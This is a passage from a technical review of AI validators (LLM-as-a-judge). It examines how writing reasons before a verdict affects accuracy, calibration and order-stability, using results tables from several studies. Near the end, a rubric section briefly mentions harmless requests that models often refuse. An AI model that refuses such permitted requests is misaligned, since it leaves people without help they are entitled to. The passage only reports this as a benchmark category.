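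Suppose on one item, 60% of chains lead to "pass" with probability 0.98 and the other 40% with probability 0.02. The overall probability of a pass is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.596. The variance within a chain is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, and the variance between chains is 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.98 − 0.02)² = 0.2212. The probability that two runs disagree is twice the total variance, or 48%.

| Format | Chance of "pass" on one run | Variance within a chain | Variance between chains | Chance that two runs disagree |
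|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0.600 | No chain; total variance 0.240 | None | 48% |
| Reasons first, 60% of chains favour "pass" | 0.596 | 0.020 | 0.221 | 48% |
| Reasons first, 95% of chains favour "pass" | 0.932 | 0.020 | 0.044 | 13% |

When the chains split 60–40, each one looks nearly certain, yet the validator is no more stable than one that gives a direct verdict with a probability of 0.6. Writing reasons makes the validator more stable only if different chains tend to reach the same conclusion, as in the last row. But if the item should fail, the validator in the last row is right on only 7% of runs.

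The format also affects how easily a developer can see the uncertainty. For a direct verdict, one run is enough: the developer adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this figure as its baseline because a single sampled "yes" or "no" discards most of the information about how confidence varies between items.

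In a reasons-first format, the same calculation gives the probability after the one chain the model happened to write, 98% or 2% in the example. To estimate the overall probability of about 60%, the developer has to generate several chains and count the verdicts. Even with twelve chains, the estimate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

### A direct test of what reasons do to the verdict distribution

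In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared verdict distributions with and without reasons. They used four validators: GPT-4o, two small general models (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), and Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for evaluation. They tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and on the 1,132 MT-Bench comparisons on which all human raters agreed.

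Each validator scored the two replies from 1 to 9 in separate prompts, scored both in one prompt, or named the better one. When a prompt contained both replies, the researchers ran it with the replies in each order and combined the results. One version of each prompt asked for a brief explanation before the judgement, and the other asked for the judgement alone.

The researchers then compared two ways of reading the result. One takes the most likely score, which is what the model writes at temperature zero, and the other takes the mean score weighted by probability, as in G-Eval. Suppose a validator gives reply A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives reply B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both replies, but the mean is 7.4 for A and 6.6 for B, so A ranks higher by the mean.

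When the validators scored RewardBench replies separately and without reasons, the most likely scores tied on 17% of items for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On these tied items, the mean was accurate 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B. Across all models, formats and test sets, the mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

Writing reasons removed much of the information that makes the mean score useful. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's separate scores fell from .103 without reasons to .039 with them on a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1, or from about 0.8 of a point to 0.3 on the original scale from 1 to 9. The researchers report spreads for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, and both models had a smaller spread with reasons in every format and on both test sets. Once the written reasons have in effect settled on a 7,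 the model puts almost all of the probability on 7, so the mean is nearly the same as the most likely score.

The table gives each validator's overall accuracy on RewardBench when the researchers used the mean.

| Validator | Separate scores, reasons first | Separate scores, direct | Choice between two, reasons first | Choice between two, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
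| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

When the mean was used as the score, direct verdicts were more accurate in 30 of the 40 comparisons that involved scoring. These comparisons cover the same four models, two scoring formats and five sets of items (MT-Bench and the four categories of RewardBench), so they amount to far fewer than 40 independent results. Most of the gains came from the small models. For separate scores on RewardBench, dropping the reasons raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 points with the most likely score. GPT-4o's accuracy with the most likely score fell by 1.1 points. A developer who reads only the score in the model's text therefore has much less to gain from dropping the reasons than one who uses the mean.

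When the small models had to name the better reply, they usually did worse without reasons. On MT-Bench, for example, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. Random choices would score about 50%, so without reasons this model tended to pick the worse reply. Yet it reached 80.9% without reasons when it scored both replies in one prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that scoring each reply serves as a reasoning step, which would explain why the model then did well without a written explanation. When GPT-4o named the better reply, leaving out reasons improved its accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it slightly on MT-Bench, from 87.3% to 85.9%.

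The researchers also had GPT-4o rank whole lists of replies. Its rankings were more accurate when it wrote them directly than when it first compared every pair in writing (86.8% versus 83.7% on MT-Bench), but the direct rankings depended more on the order in which the replies appeared. For choices between two replies, however, severe order effects were more common with reasons than without. So even within this study, reasons had no consistent effect on stability.

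The fall in spread from .103 to .039 does not show that reasons made GPT-4o more stable from run to run. Wang and colleagues generated one chain per prompt, always taking the most likely next token, and measured the distribution of verdicts after that chain. The .039 therefore leaves out variation between chains, while the .103 includes all the variation in a direct verdict. In the pass-or-fail example with the 60–40 split, the standard deviation is 0.14 once the chain is fixed but 0.49 overall, the same as for the direct verdict. Testing stability would have required several chains for each item. They acknowledge that they did not try combining many chains, and that they used only one prompt design for reasons in each format.

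A narrower distribution isn't harmful in itself. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that written steps made models' answer distributions more concentrated, and that the distributions were more concentrated for correct answers than for wrong ones. Its tests included multiple-choice mathematics and coin-flip puzzles, where a chain of reasoning can work out the one right answer. A model choosing between two decent replies can't calculate its preference this way, so its initial uncertainty may be more informative than the conclusion of one chain.

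This explanation doesn't fit all of Wang and colleagues' results. In RewardBench's reasoning category, where working through the problem should help most, Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate without reasons when it scored each answer separately. Dropping the reasons raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 81.9% when the mean score was used, but only from 60.8% to 64.8% when the most likely score was used, so most of the gain depended on the mean. A small model's short explanations may contain too little correct working to make up for the lost information.

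### Limits on overconfident probabilities in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues met the same problem in 2022, so they limited their validator's probabilities after it had written reasons. When the validator gave no reasons, training a second model on its probabilities worked much better than training it on labels of 0 or 1. They suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that choices given a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. When the validator gave reasons and its probabilities weren't limited, the final chatbot learned to give more extreme responses.

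Bai and colleagues pointed out that graded probabilities would require several chains for each comparison. With a single chain, limiting the probabilities to 20–80% improved the results slightly, and the 40–60% range they chose improved them further. They judged the results by the chatbot's behaviour and did not measure whether the validator's verdicts became more accurate.

In the 60–40 example, the narrower range turns 0.98 into 0.60 and 0.02 into 0.40, so the second model learns a weak preference from every comparison. But an item on which every chain favours "pass" gets the same 0.60 as an item on which only 60% of them do. The narrower range reduces the damage from false certainty but can't restore how much the chains disagree.

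### Verdict distributions in newer models

Developers can't see the verdict distribution for many newer models. Qi and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, Anthropic did not provide token probabilities for its Claude models, and OpenAI hid them whenever reasoning was on.

Where the probabilities are available, they may be of little use. On three public test sets, GPT-4.1 mini wrote an analysis and then a verdict in a fixed format, and at least 99.4% of its verdicts had a probability above 0.999. Qi and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. That chance would be 0.5 if the probabilities were useless for telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and it was 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51 on the three sets. The probabilities did better on some of Indeed's own criteria, scoring 0.91 for checking whether a text attributed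 anything to its source at all, so a written analysis does not always make them useless.

Qi and colleagues get a better estimate of confidence from the reasons. Their method calculates the share of steps that agree with the verdict, how one-sided the individual findings are, and how much of the quoted evidence is real. A small statistical model, fitted on items with known answers, combines these figures with simpler ones such as the length of the analysis. The model scored 0.72, 0.74 and 0.91 on the three public sets. This estimate needs only one chain, but it can't measure how often another chain would have led to the opposite verdict.

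Repeated runs can reveal that. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, had reasoning models compare the same two answers up to 20 times, with half of the runs in each order. They too found that the verdict was nearly fixed once a chain was complete, so they estimated the distribution by counting the verdicts from different chains. A simple majority treats a vote of 5 to 4 like a vote of 9 to 0. Their method instead calculates the margin as

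½ × log((wins for A + 1) / (wins for B + 1)),

which is about 0.09 for the first vote and 1.15 for the second. It combines this margin with the number of ties, using three parameters fitted to a small set of items with known answers.

On factual questions from RewardBench 2, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a majority vote fell from 45.0% with four chains to 42.4% with twelve, while its accuracy with the new method rose from 53.6% to 56.6%. More votes don't help when the most common verdict is wrong, and ties were part of the problem. In a separate test on translations, slight changes in the prompt's wording moved the model's share of ties from 12.4% to 37.6%. The new method learns from the known answers, so it can correct for a model that declares too many or too few ties.

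Some disagreement between chains may be worth keeping. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) argues that a validator should predict how a group of experts would divide, since experts may read the same item differently. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, train validators to match the spread of human ratings. If 60% of experts would pass an essay, a validator that passes it on 60% of runs reflects their opinion better than one that always passes it. But a validator that doesn't know what the experts think could produce the same 60–40 split, so *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* uses existing human labels to estimate how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement among experts and how much from the validator's lack of knowledge.

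## Experiments that change only the prompt

The most direct test of written reasons is to give one model the same items twice, once with a prompt that asks for reasons and once with one that doesn't. In studies of this kind since 2023, reasons have helped most when the model was weak or when the prompt gave little detail about what makes an answer good. Some of the gains came from other changes in the prompt's wording. Reasons improved stability more than accuracy in the study that measured both most clearly.

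### Early gains with ChatGPT

Chiang and Lee (2023) used SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that human raters had scored from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. They had ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, rate each summary 20 times at temperature 1, and they averaged the ratings. They compared four prompts that differed in what ChatGPT had to write. The table gives the Pearson correlation between ChatGPT's average ratings and the human ratings.

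| What the prompt asked for | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| A rating, in any form | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| A rating, then an explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| An analysis, then a rating | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

On all four qualities, asking for reasons before or after the score gave higher correlations than asking for the score alone. This is the main evidence behind Chiang and Lee's advice to always ask for an explanation or an analysis.

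The free-form prompt in the second row makes the result harder to interpret. The score-only prompt ended with the name of the quality and the words "score only", while the free-form prompt ended by asking how coherent the summary was on a scale from 1 to 5. The free-form prompt allowed ChatGPT to explain its rating, and Chiang and Lee at first assumed that explanations had caused the improvement. But when they read the replies, they found that most contained only a number.

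Changing the wording therefore raised the correlation for coherence by 0.116, even though the model wrote almost no reasons. That is 40% of the gain from analysing first. For fluency, the wording accounts for nearly the whole gain. If dropping the words "score only" also helped the prompts that asked for reasons, the free-form prompt is the fairer baseline. Compared with that prompt, analysing first raised the correlation by 0.175 for coherence and 0.120 for relevance, but by only 0.061 for consistency and 0.002 for fluency.

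Asking for an explanation after the rating also helped, although the explanation itself can't have influenced the rating. Compared with the free-form prompt, the verdict-first prompt raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.460 to 0.557 for coherence and from 0.324 to 0.509 for relevance. Chiang and Lee guess that ChatGPT tends to give ratings that are easy to explain. That would account for the improvement only if ratings close to human ones are easier to explain than others.

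*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for validators, gives some reason to doubt this assumption. When a validator's verdict was wrong, human annotators could infer that verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from only 2%. Models can evidently argue clearly for a wrong verdict. A simpler explanation for Chiang and Lee's result is that any change to the prompt shifts the ratings, and asking for an explanation happened to improve ChatGPT's.

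Other studies have also found that wording matters. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had three models (Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1 70B) judge 100 answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each model saw a reference answer and ruled the answer under review true or false. Two of the prompts did not ask for an explanation. One requested a true-or-false verdict, and the other told the model to write only "True" or "False". The models' majority verdict agreed with the human majority at a kappa of 0.66 with the looser prompt and 0.79 with the stricter one. Restricting the output therefore went with better verdicts here, whereas it had made ChatGPT's ratings worse. With 100 items, each kappa has a standard error of about 0.06, so part of the difference may be chance.

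Adding a question to the prompt can bring some of the improvement that developers expect from asking for reasons. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna rated explanations that a system had given for denying a request. In one prompt, it first rated whether acting on the explanation would work and then rated the explanation's overall quality. The quality ratings separated good explanations from bad ones with an AUROC (the chance that a good item scores higher than a bad one) of 0.94, compared with 0.89 when the prompt asked only about quality. An experiment that compares a reasons-first prompt with a single direct prompt can't separate effects like this from the effect of reasoning.

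### How robust the early gains were

Chiang and Lee checked whether the correlations held up under other settings. Their baseline was a score-only prompt that included G-Eval's list of evaluation steps. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.3, the correlation for coherence fell from 0.450 to 0.356 with this baseline, but only from 0.635 to 0.589 when ChatGPT analysed first. Adding an instruction to act as a human annotator lowered the baseline's correlation to 0.308 and left the analysis-first prompt's at 0.589. Chiang and Lee did not measure whether ChatGPT gave a summary the same rating each time.

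The averaging probably explains part of this. At a low temperature, repeated direct ratings are nearly identical, so their average contains little more information than a single rating. Repeated analyses can still differ and lead to different ratings. Averaging over many analyses keeps this variation, which Wang, Zhang and Choi lost when they read the verdict distribution after a single analysis. This may be why asking for reasons worked well in Chiang and Lee's experiment and often badly in Wang, Zhang and Choi's.

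The gains were less consistent on a second set, Topical-Chat, which has 360 replies from 60 conversations. Chiang and Lee calculated correlations both across all replies and within each conversation. Within conversations, explaining after the rating raised the correlation from 0.431 to 0.621 for naturalness and from 0.666 to 0.771 for groundedness, which is how well a reply uses the facts supplied. It lowered the correlation from 0.507 to 0.472 for coherence and from 0.631 to 0.610 for engagingness. Analysing before rating gave the same pattern of two gains and two losses.

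The paper's headline Topical-Chat figures for analysing first are probably a copying error. They match the within-conversation figures to the third decimal for all four qualities, while the figures for every other prompt differ between the two calculations. If they were copied, the much better headline results for analysing first, such as groundedness rising from 0.358 to 0.725, come from comparing figures calculated by two different methods.

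Chiang and Lee also noticed that a model follows the criteria in its prompt more closely when it writes an analysis before its rating. The G-Eval prompt for fluency used a scale from 1 to 3 and different criteria from those the human raters had followed. With these mismatched criteria, the analysis-first ratings agreed much less with the human ones. If the same is true of validators, the value of asking for reasons depends on the criteria they are given.

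### Reasons as a substitute for criteria

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o score responses from 1 to 5, either directly or after writing detailed feedback. The full prompt contained criteria, with a description of each score, and a reference answer that deserved a 5. Other versions left out the criteria, the reference answer or both.

The researchers used two test sets. BIGGEN-Bench covers nine kinds of task, including tool use and instruction following, and people wrote its criteria. EvalBiasBench contains correct answers alongside answers that appeal to validators' known biases. GPT-4o, which was also the validator, wrote the criteria for EvalBiasBench. The validator scored each response five times. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the five scores agreed, and for BIGGEN-Bench the researchers also correlated the average score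 with human scores. Each cell below gives the figure for direct verdicts, then the figure for verdicts given after reasons.

| Included in the prompt | BIGGEN-Bench, correlation with human scores | BIGGEN-Bench, alpha | EvalBiasBench, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.664 → 0.666 | 0.912 → 0.908 | 0.855 → 0.865 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 → 0.591 | 0.818 → 0.909 | 0.856 → 0.839 |
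| Criteria only | 0.641 → 0.638 | 0.910 → 0.921 | 0.647 → 0.869 |
| Neither | 0.422 → 0.487 | 0.833 → 0.896 | 0.650 → 0.811 |

Asking for reasons changed almost nothing with the full prompt, but when information was missing, it improved stability much more than accuracy. On BIGGEN-Bench, removing the criteria lowered both the alpha and the correlation of direct verdicts by 0.094. Writing reasons restored 0.091 of the lost alpha but only 0.021 of the lost correlation. With both the criteria and the reference answer removed, reasons restored about 80% of the lost alpha and 27% of the lost correlation. GPT-4o could apparently work out its own standard and apply it consistently, but that standard differed from the one the human raters had used.

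On EvalBiasBench, stability depended on the reference answer rather than the criteria. Without a reference answer, the alpha of direct verdicts fell from 0.855 to 0.647, and asking for reasons raised it to 0.869. Without the criteria, alpha did not fall, and asking for reasons lowered it slightly, from 0.856 to 0.839. This is the table's only clear case of reasons making scores less stable, and the difference is small enough that it could be noise.

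The results for EvalBiasBench also don't show whether the scores were accurate, because the researchers reported no comparison with correct scores for that benchmark. A higher alpha doesn't always mean that repeated scores were closer together, because alpha can also rise when a prompt makes GPT-4o use more of the scale.

Yamauchi and colleagues recommend asking for scores directly and averaging them. Without criteria, a single score at temperature zero correlated with human scores at 0.507 when GPT-4o answered directly and 0.571 when it wrote reasons first. Averaging five direct scores gave 0.570, about the same as one score with reasons, and five scores take far less text than one piece of detailed feedback. With neither criteria nor a reference answer, averaging five direct scores gave 0.422, lower than the 0.466 for one score with reasons. The study tested reasons only on GPT-4o and only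 in English, so the pattern may differ for other models and languages.

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) studied another kind of stability, whether a validator gives an answer the same score after translation. They had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 5 on XQuAD, a reading test with 1,191 questions in 11 languages, and WMT23, a translation test with 196 items in 8 languages. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, counting each language as a rater.

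With a short general rubric, asking GPT-4o for an explanation raised kappa from 0.252 to 0.321 on XQuAD and from 0.113 to 0.128 on WMT23. With detailed rules for each score, the gains shrank to 0.009 and 0.005, which matches the finding that reasons add little once the criteria are thorough. But the detailed rules alone didn't make GPT-4o more consistent, and it was most consistent on both test sets when given the general rubric and asked for an explanation.

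Fu and Liu gave the validator only correct answers, so every score should have been a 5. On XQuAD with the general rubric, the average score fell from 4.66 to 4.57 when GPT-4o explained its scores. It became slightly less accurate by this measure, but more consistent across languages. The two changes may be connected, because when nearly all scores are 5, kappa treats most agreement as chance, and a validator that gives more low scores can get a higher kappa without agreeing with itself more often. The lack of wrong answers seriously limits the study's evidence about accuracy, since a validator that gave every answer a 5 would have looked perfect.

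Asking for reasons also added little in Badshah and Sajjad's experiment, where every validator had a reference answer. Their main prompt asked for a verdict and a brief explanation, while a stricter one asked only for true or false. The three models' majority verdict had a kappa of 0.79 with the human majority under both prompts. Asking for explanations raised Llama-3.1 70B's kappa from 0.71 to 0.77, but changed Mistral 7B's and GPT-3.5's by only 0.01 each. The main prompt mentioned the verdict before the explanation, so the models may often have written them in that order.

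Badshah and Sajjad also ran the main prompt five times at temperature zero. The explanations varied between runs, but the verdicts were consistent. When a validator only has to compare an answer with a reference, it can give many different explanations for the same verdict.

### Easy and hard choices

Feng and colleagues tested more models with SAGE. In their main prompt, they asked 13 models to explain and then choose the better of two answers or declare a tie. They repeated the experiment with a prompt that asked only for the verdict. In SAGE's easy set, the six answers to each question came from six models of very different ability, while in the hard set one model wrote all six. The table shows, for seven of the models, how unstable the verdicts were when the two answers in a pair were swapped.

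| Validator | Easy pairs, reasons first | Easy pairs, direct | Hard pairs, reasons first | Hard pairs, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.143 | 0.152 | 0.436 | 0.447 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.164 | 0.152 | 0.502 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.388 | 0.386 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.413 | 0.649 |
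| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 0.364 | 0.573 | 0.625 |

On easy pairs, 10 of the 13 models became less consistent without reasons, and average instability rose from 0.147 to 0.166. On hard pairs, seven became less consistent and six more consistent. The average still rose, from 0.413 to 0.436, but Qwen3-30B accounted for about three quarters of the increase. Among the other 12 models, the average rose from 0.413 to 0.419.

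A developer can't predict from a model's general ability whether giving reasons will make it more consistent on hard pairs. Feng and colleagues suggest that weaker models need reasons to be consistent on these pairs, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 do not, but their figures fit this poorly. With reasons, DeepSeek-V3 was the third least consistent of the 13 models on hard pairs. GPT-4o mini was the second least consistent, and it also improved when it stopped explaining. Qwen3-30B became far less consistent without reasons, yet the much smaller Qwen3-4B hardly changed.

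The type of question may matter more. On easy pairs in mathematics, 12 of the 13 models were less consistent without reasons, but on hard pairs nine were more consistent without them. This may be because easy pairs often contain one right answer and one wrong one, and working through the problem shows which is which. When one model wrote both answers, both may be right, and the validator then has to choose between them on some other difference. The difference it picks could depend on the order of the answers, as happened with GPT-4 and the answers about business etiquette in Japan.

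The researchers also checked how often a model gave the higher score to the answer it preferred in a direct choice. Without reasons, the scores and choices matched less often on easy pairs for nine of the 13 models, and more often on hard pairs, also for nine. For GPT-4o mini, for instance, removing the reasons lowered the match rate from 70% to 63% on easy pairs and raised it from 34% to 38% on hard ones.

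These results mostly concern sensitivity to order. In a separate check, the instability of Qwen3-4B on hard pairs stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, so random sampling contributed little to it. The results don't show whether any of the models chose the better answer more often when asked for reasons.

Asking for only a verdict may not have removed all reasoning, either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, so they may have worked through the comparison before writing the verdict. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) studies models that keep thinking when told not to. For such models, the experiment compares reasoning plus a written explanation with reasoning alone, so one would expect a small difference.

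### One rubric for all comparisons

Feng and colleagues think much of the inconsistency on hard pairs comes from shifting criteria. When comparing answers to the same question, a validator might pick the more detailed answer in one pair and the more concise answer in the next. They call this situational preference. To test the idea, they had the validator write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers. Instability fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to fit a single ranking fell by 11.0%.

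A reasons-first prompt lets the validator choose new criteria each time. A shared rubric fixes the criteria in advance, which removes one source of variation between chains. But a flaw in the rubric affects all 30 verdicts on a question, and SAGE's measures would not reveal the flaw.

Chiang and Lee tested whether G-Eval's evaluation steps, which a language model also wrote in advance, improve accuracy. On SummEval, adding the steps to a score-only prompt raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.344 to 0.450 for coherence but lowered it from 0.361 to 0.319 for fluency. On Topical-Chat, the steps made no significant difference for three qualities and lowered the correlation for groundedness. Chiang and Lee note that the steps often just paraphrased the criteria already in the prompt. Model-written criteria can make a validator's verdicts more stable, but they improve accuracy only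 if they add something useful to the prompt.

More written argument did not consistently help either. In another SAGE test, copies of a model took on roles such as critic, psychologist and scientist, and debated which answer was better. Debate raised Qwen3-4B's instability from 0.129 to 0.334 on easy pairs and from 0.386 to 0.651 on hard ones. It raised Qwen3-30B's instability from 0.180 to 0.261 on easy pairs but lowered it from 0.649 to 0.518 on hard ones.

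The starting figures in this comparison are those for direct verdicts. Debate was worse in all four cases than the ordinary reasons-first prompt, which gave Qwen3-30B an instability of 0.413 on hard pairs. Changing the number of rounds, the roles or the way the copies exchanged arguments did not fix this.

Feng and colleagues also varied how long a model reasoned, using the low, medium and high reasoning-effort settings of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The model's consistency improved as the effort increased, but they describe the improvement as minor and report that the shared rubric improved consistency more.

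### A small model and a stronger one in 2026

*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) reports a comparison that uses newer models and has correct labels. It uses NormAd-ETI, a benchmark of 2,615 short stories about everyday etiquette in 75 countries. The model reads a story and decides whether a character's action is acceptable, unacceptable or neither, where "neither" should mean that the rule paired with the story doesn't apply to it. Like a validator, the model applies a criterion to a text and returns a verdict, although it judges behaviour instead of a piece of work.

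The prompt contained either the specific rule, a country with a general value such as respect for the host's time, or only a country. When the prompt contained less, the model had to supply more of the criterion itself.

Singh and colleagues ran two models on the same stories at temperature zero, with and without a short written rationale before the answer. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with its hidden reasoning switched off, and Gemma-4B, a small open model from Google. The table gives the results for direct verdicts, followed by the change when the model wrote a rationale. The last two rows give Youden's J for a simpler test that used only the 1,818 stories to which the rule applied. J is the share of acceptable actions the model accepted plus the share of unacceptable ones it rejected, minus 1. A J of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

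| Model and measure | Rule given | Country and value given | Only country given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, accuracy with three labels | 89.5% (−2.5 points) | 62.6% (−0.1) | 55.9% (+0.3) |
| Gemma-4B, accuracy with three labels | 80.2% (+4.0 points) | 62.7% (+1.9) | 49.5% (+5.5) |
| GPT-5.6, J for acceptable or not | 0.964 (−0.008) | 0.719 (+0.028) | 0.568 (+0.036) |
| Gemma-4B, J for acceptable or not | 0.941 (+0.020) | 0.728 (+0.060) | 0.430 (+0.157) |

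The simpler test shows both patterns from the earlier studies. Asking for reasons helped the small model more than the stronger one, and it helped both models more as the prompt gave less guidance. When the prompt included the rule, GPT-5.6 had almost no room to improve.

With three labels and the rule in the prompt, asking GPT-5.6 for reasons made it less accurate, mainly on stories the rule did not apply to. It correctly answered "neither" on 72% of these stories when it answered directly and on 63% when it gave reasons. Gemma-4B instead improved from 42% to 55% when it gave reasons.

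Giving reasons seems to have helped the small model, Gemma-4B, separate whether a rule was relevant from whether an action was acceptable. In a further test, Singh and colleagues asked only whether the rule was relevant to the action, and told the model not to judge whether the action was acceptable. Among stories to which the rule did apply, Gemma-4B wrongly called the rule irrelevant 56 percentage points more often when the action was unacceptable than when it was acceptable. With a written rationale, this gap shrank to 15 points. GPT-5.6 had almost no gap without a rationale, and a gap of about 2 points with one.

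More verdicts changed than the net changes in accuracy show. When the prompt gave only a country, writing a rationale went with a different answer from GPT-5.6 on 7.2% of the stories, or about 190, but it got only about eight more right overall. Gemma-4B changed its answer on 14.8% and got about 144 more right.

These percentages compare two different prompts, so they are not flip rates. Singh and colleagues ran each prompt once, so some of the changes might also have appeared between two runs of the same prompt, even at temperature zero. For Gemma-4B, the two prompts also ran on different software, which may have changed some of its answers. Running each prompt twice would have shown how much of the change was due to the rationale, and whether the rationale made either model's verdicts more repeatable.

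## Experiments that switch a model's reasoning mode on or off

Many recent models can run with their reasoning mode on or off, so researchers can have one model judge the same items both ways. In small models, reasoning has made verdicts much more accurate on mathematics and code, and less sensitive to the order of the answers. When newer models had a reference answer, the amount of reasoning barely affected their accuracy.

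### How this differs from changing the prompt

A prompt for reasons tells the model to explain itself to a reader, whereas a reasoning mode relies on a skill the model learned in training. Developers give the model problems with checkable answers, often in mathematics and code, and reward correct answers. The model learns to write long workings in which it tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts again. These workings don't have to convince a reader, and companies often hide them.

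Switching a model's reasoning mode on or off avoids the wording effects that complicated Chiang and Lee's comparison of prompts. With Alibaba's Qwen3 models, a researcher can keep the same prompt and change one software setting.

Turning reasoning on or off still doesn't fix how much a model writes before its verdict. A model with reasoning off may write a short explanation first if the prompt asks for one, and a model with reasoning on may write anything from a sentence to several pages. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models on moral questions and found that a Claude model averaged 33 tokens of reasoning per call, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639.

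Skill at solving problems also may not carry over to judging other people's solutions. Some developers train models specifically to reason as validators, but the models in this section learned to reason for general use.

### Small models on RewardBench

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models chose the better of two replies from RewardBench, judging each pair in both orders. RewardBench covers ordinary chat, hard chat (where the worse reply often looks appealing), safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code). The table gives accuracy with reasoning off, then on.

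| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 47.8% → 48.1% | 51.5% → 70.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5% → 93.0% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 65.8% → 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1% → 96.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

Averaged over the four categories, reasoning added 10.5 percentage points for the 4B model and about 10 for each smaller model. But the smallest model improved most on ordinary chat, where the 4B model had almost no room to improve. On hard chat, the 4B model gained 18.7 points and the smallest gained 2.

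The smallest model's scores on hard chat and safety stayed below 50%, and Jayarao and colleagues conclude from this that a validator needs a minimum level of ability. The model was probably guessing on these items rather than doing worse than chance. With reasoning on, 7% of its replies on hard chat contained no verdict in the required format. If the researchers counted those replies as errors, the model was right on about half of the rest.

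Reasoning also made the 4B model more stable. The share of pairs on which it gave the same verdict in both orders rose from 83.4% to 91.3%, averaged over the categories. Most of the gain came from mathematics and code, where consistency rose from 76.4% to 96.4%. On ordinary chat, consistency stayed at 95.3%.

The 4B model became more consistent with reasoning on because it judged more pairs correctly in both orders. When the two orders give opposite verdicts, exactly one of them is right, so accuracy equals the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders plus half the share with inconsistent verdicts. On hard chat, this implies that the 4B model was right in both orders on about 47% of pairs without reasoning and 69% with it. The share it got wrong in both orders fell from about 26% to 11%. These figures are approximate because the consistency test used a sample of 1,000 items.

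The researchers also added misleading information to the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the answers. With such information in the prompt, consistency rose from 86.6% to 91.8% with reasoning. When another model had padded the worse answer with redundant sentences, consistency rose from 73.9% to 83.5%. Reasoning helped less when the prompt attributed an answer to a named source such as ChatGPT or a human expert: average consistency rose from 91.2% to 93.2%, but it fell by 2 points on hard chat.

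A smaller test in 23 languages gave similar results. The 4B model's average accuracy rose from 75.6% to 84.5%, with a gain of 20 points in mathematics and code and no gain in ordinary chat.

### When a rubric beat reasoning

A rubric improved accuracy on safety items more than reasoning did. The 4B model was right on 95.3% of them with a rubric and reasoning off, compared with 87.7% with reasoning on and no rubric. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, which is to apply a policy, and a model can't work out a company's policy on refusals by reasoning more.

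However, the rubrics contained much of the answer. The researchers wrote a separate rubric for each group of items. The one for dangerous requests stated that the correct behaviour was to refuse, while the one for harmless requests that models often refuse stated that a response was required. In real use, a validator has to decide which kind of request it is judging, which is often the hard part. The 7.6-point advantage is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary safety rubric would work better than reasoning.

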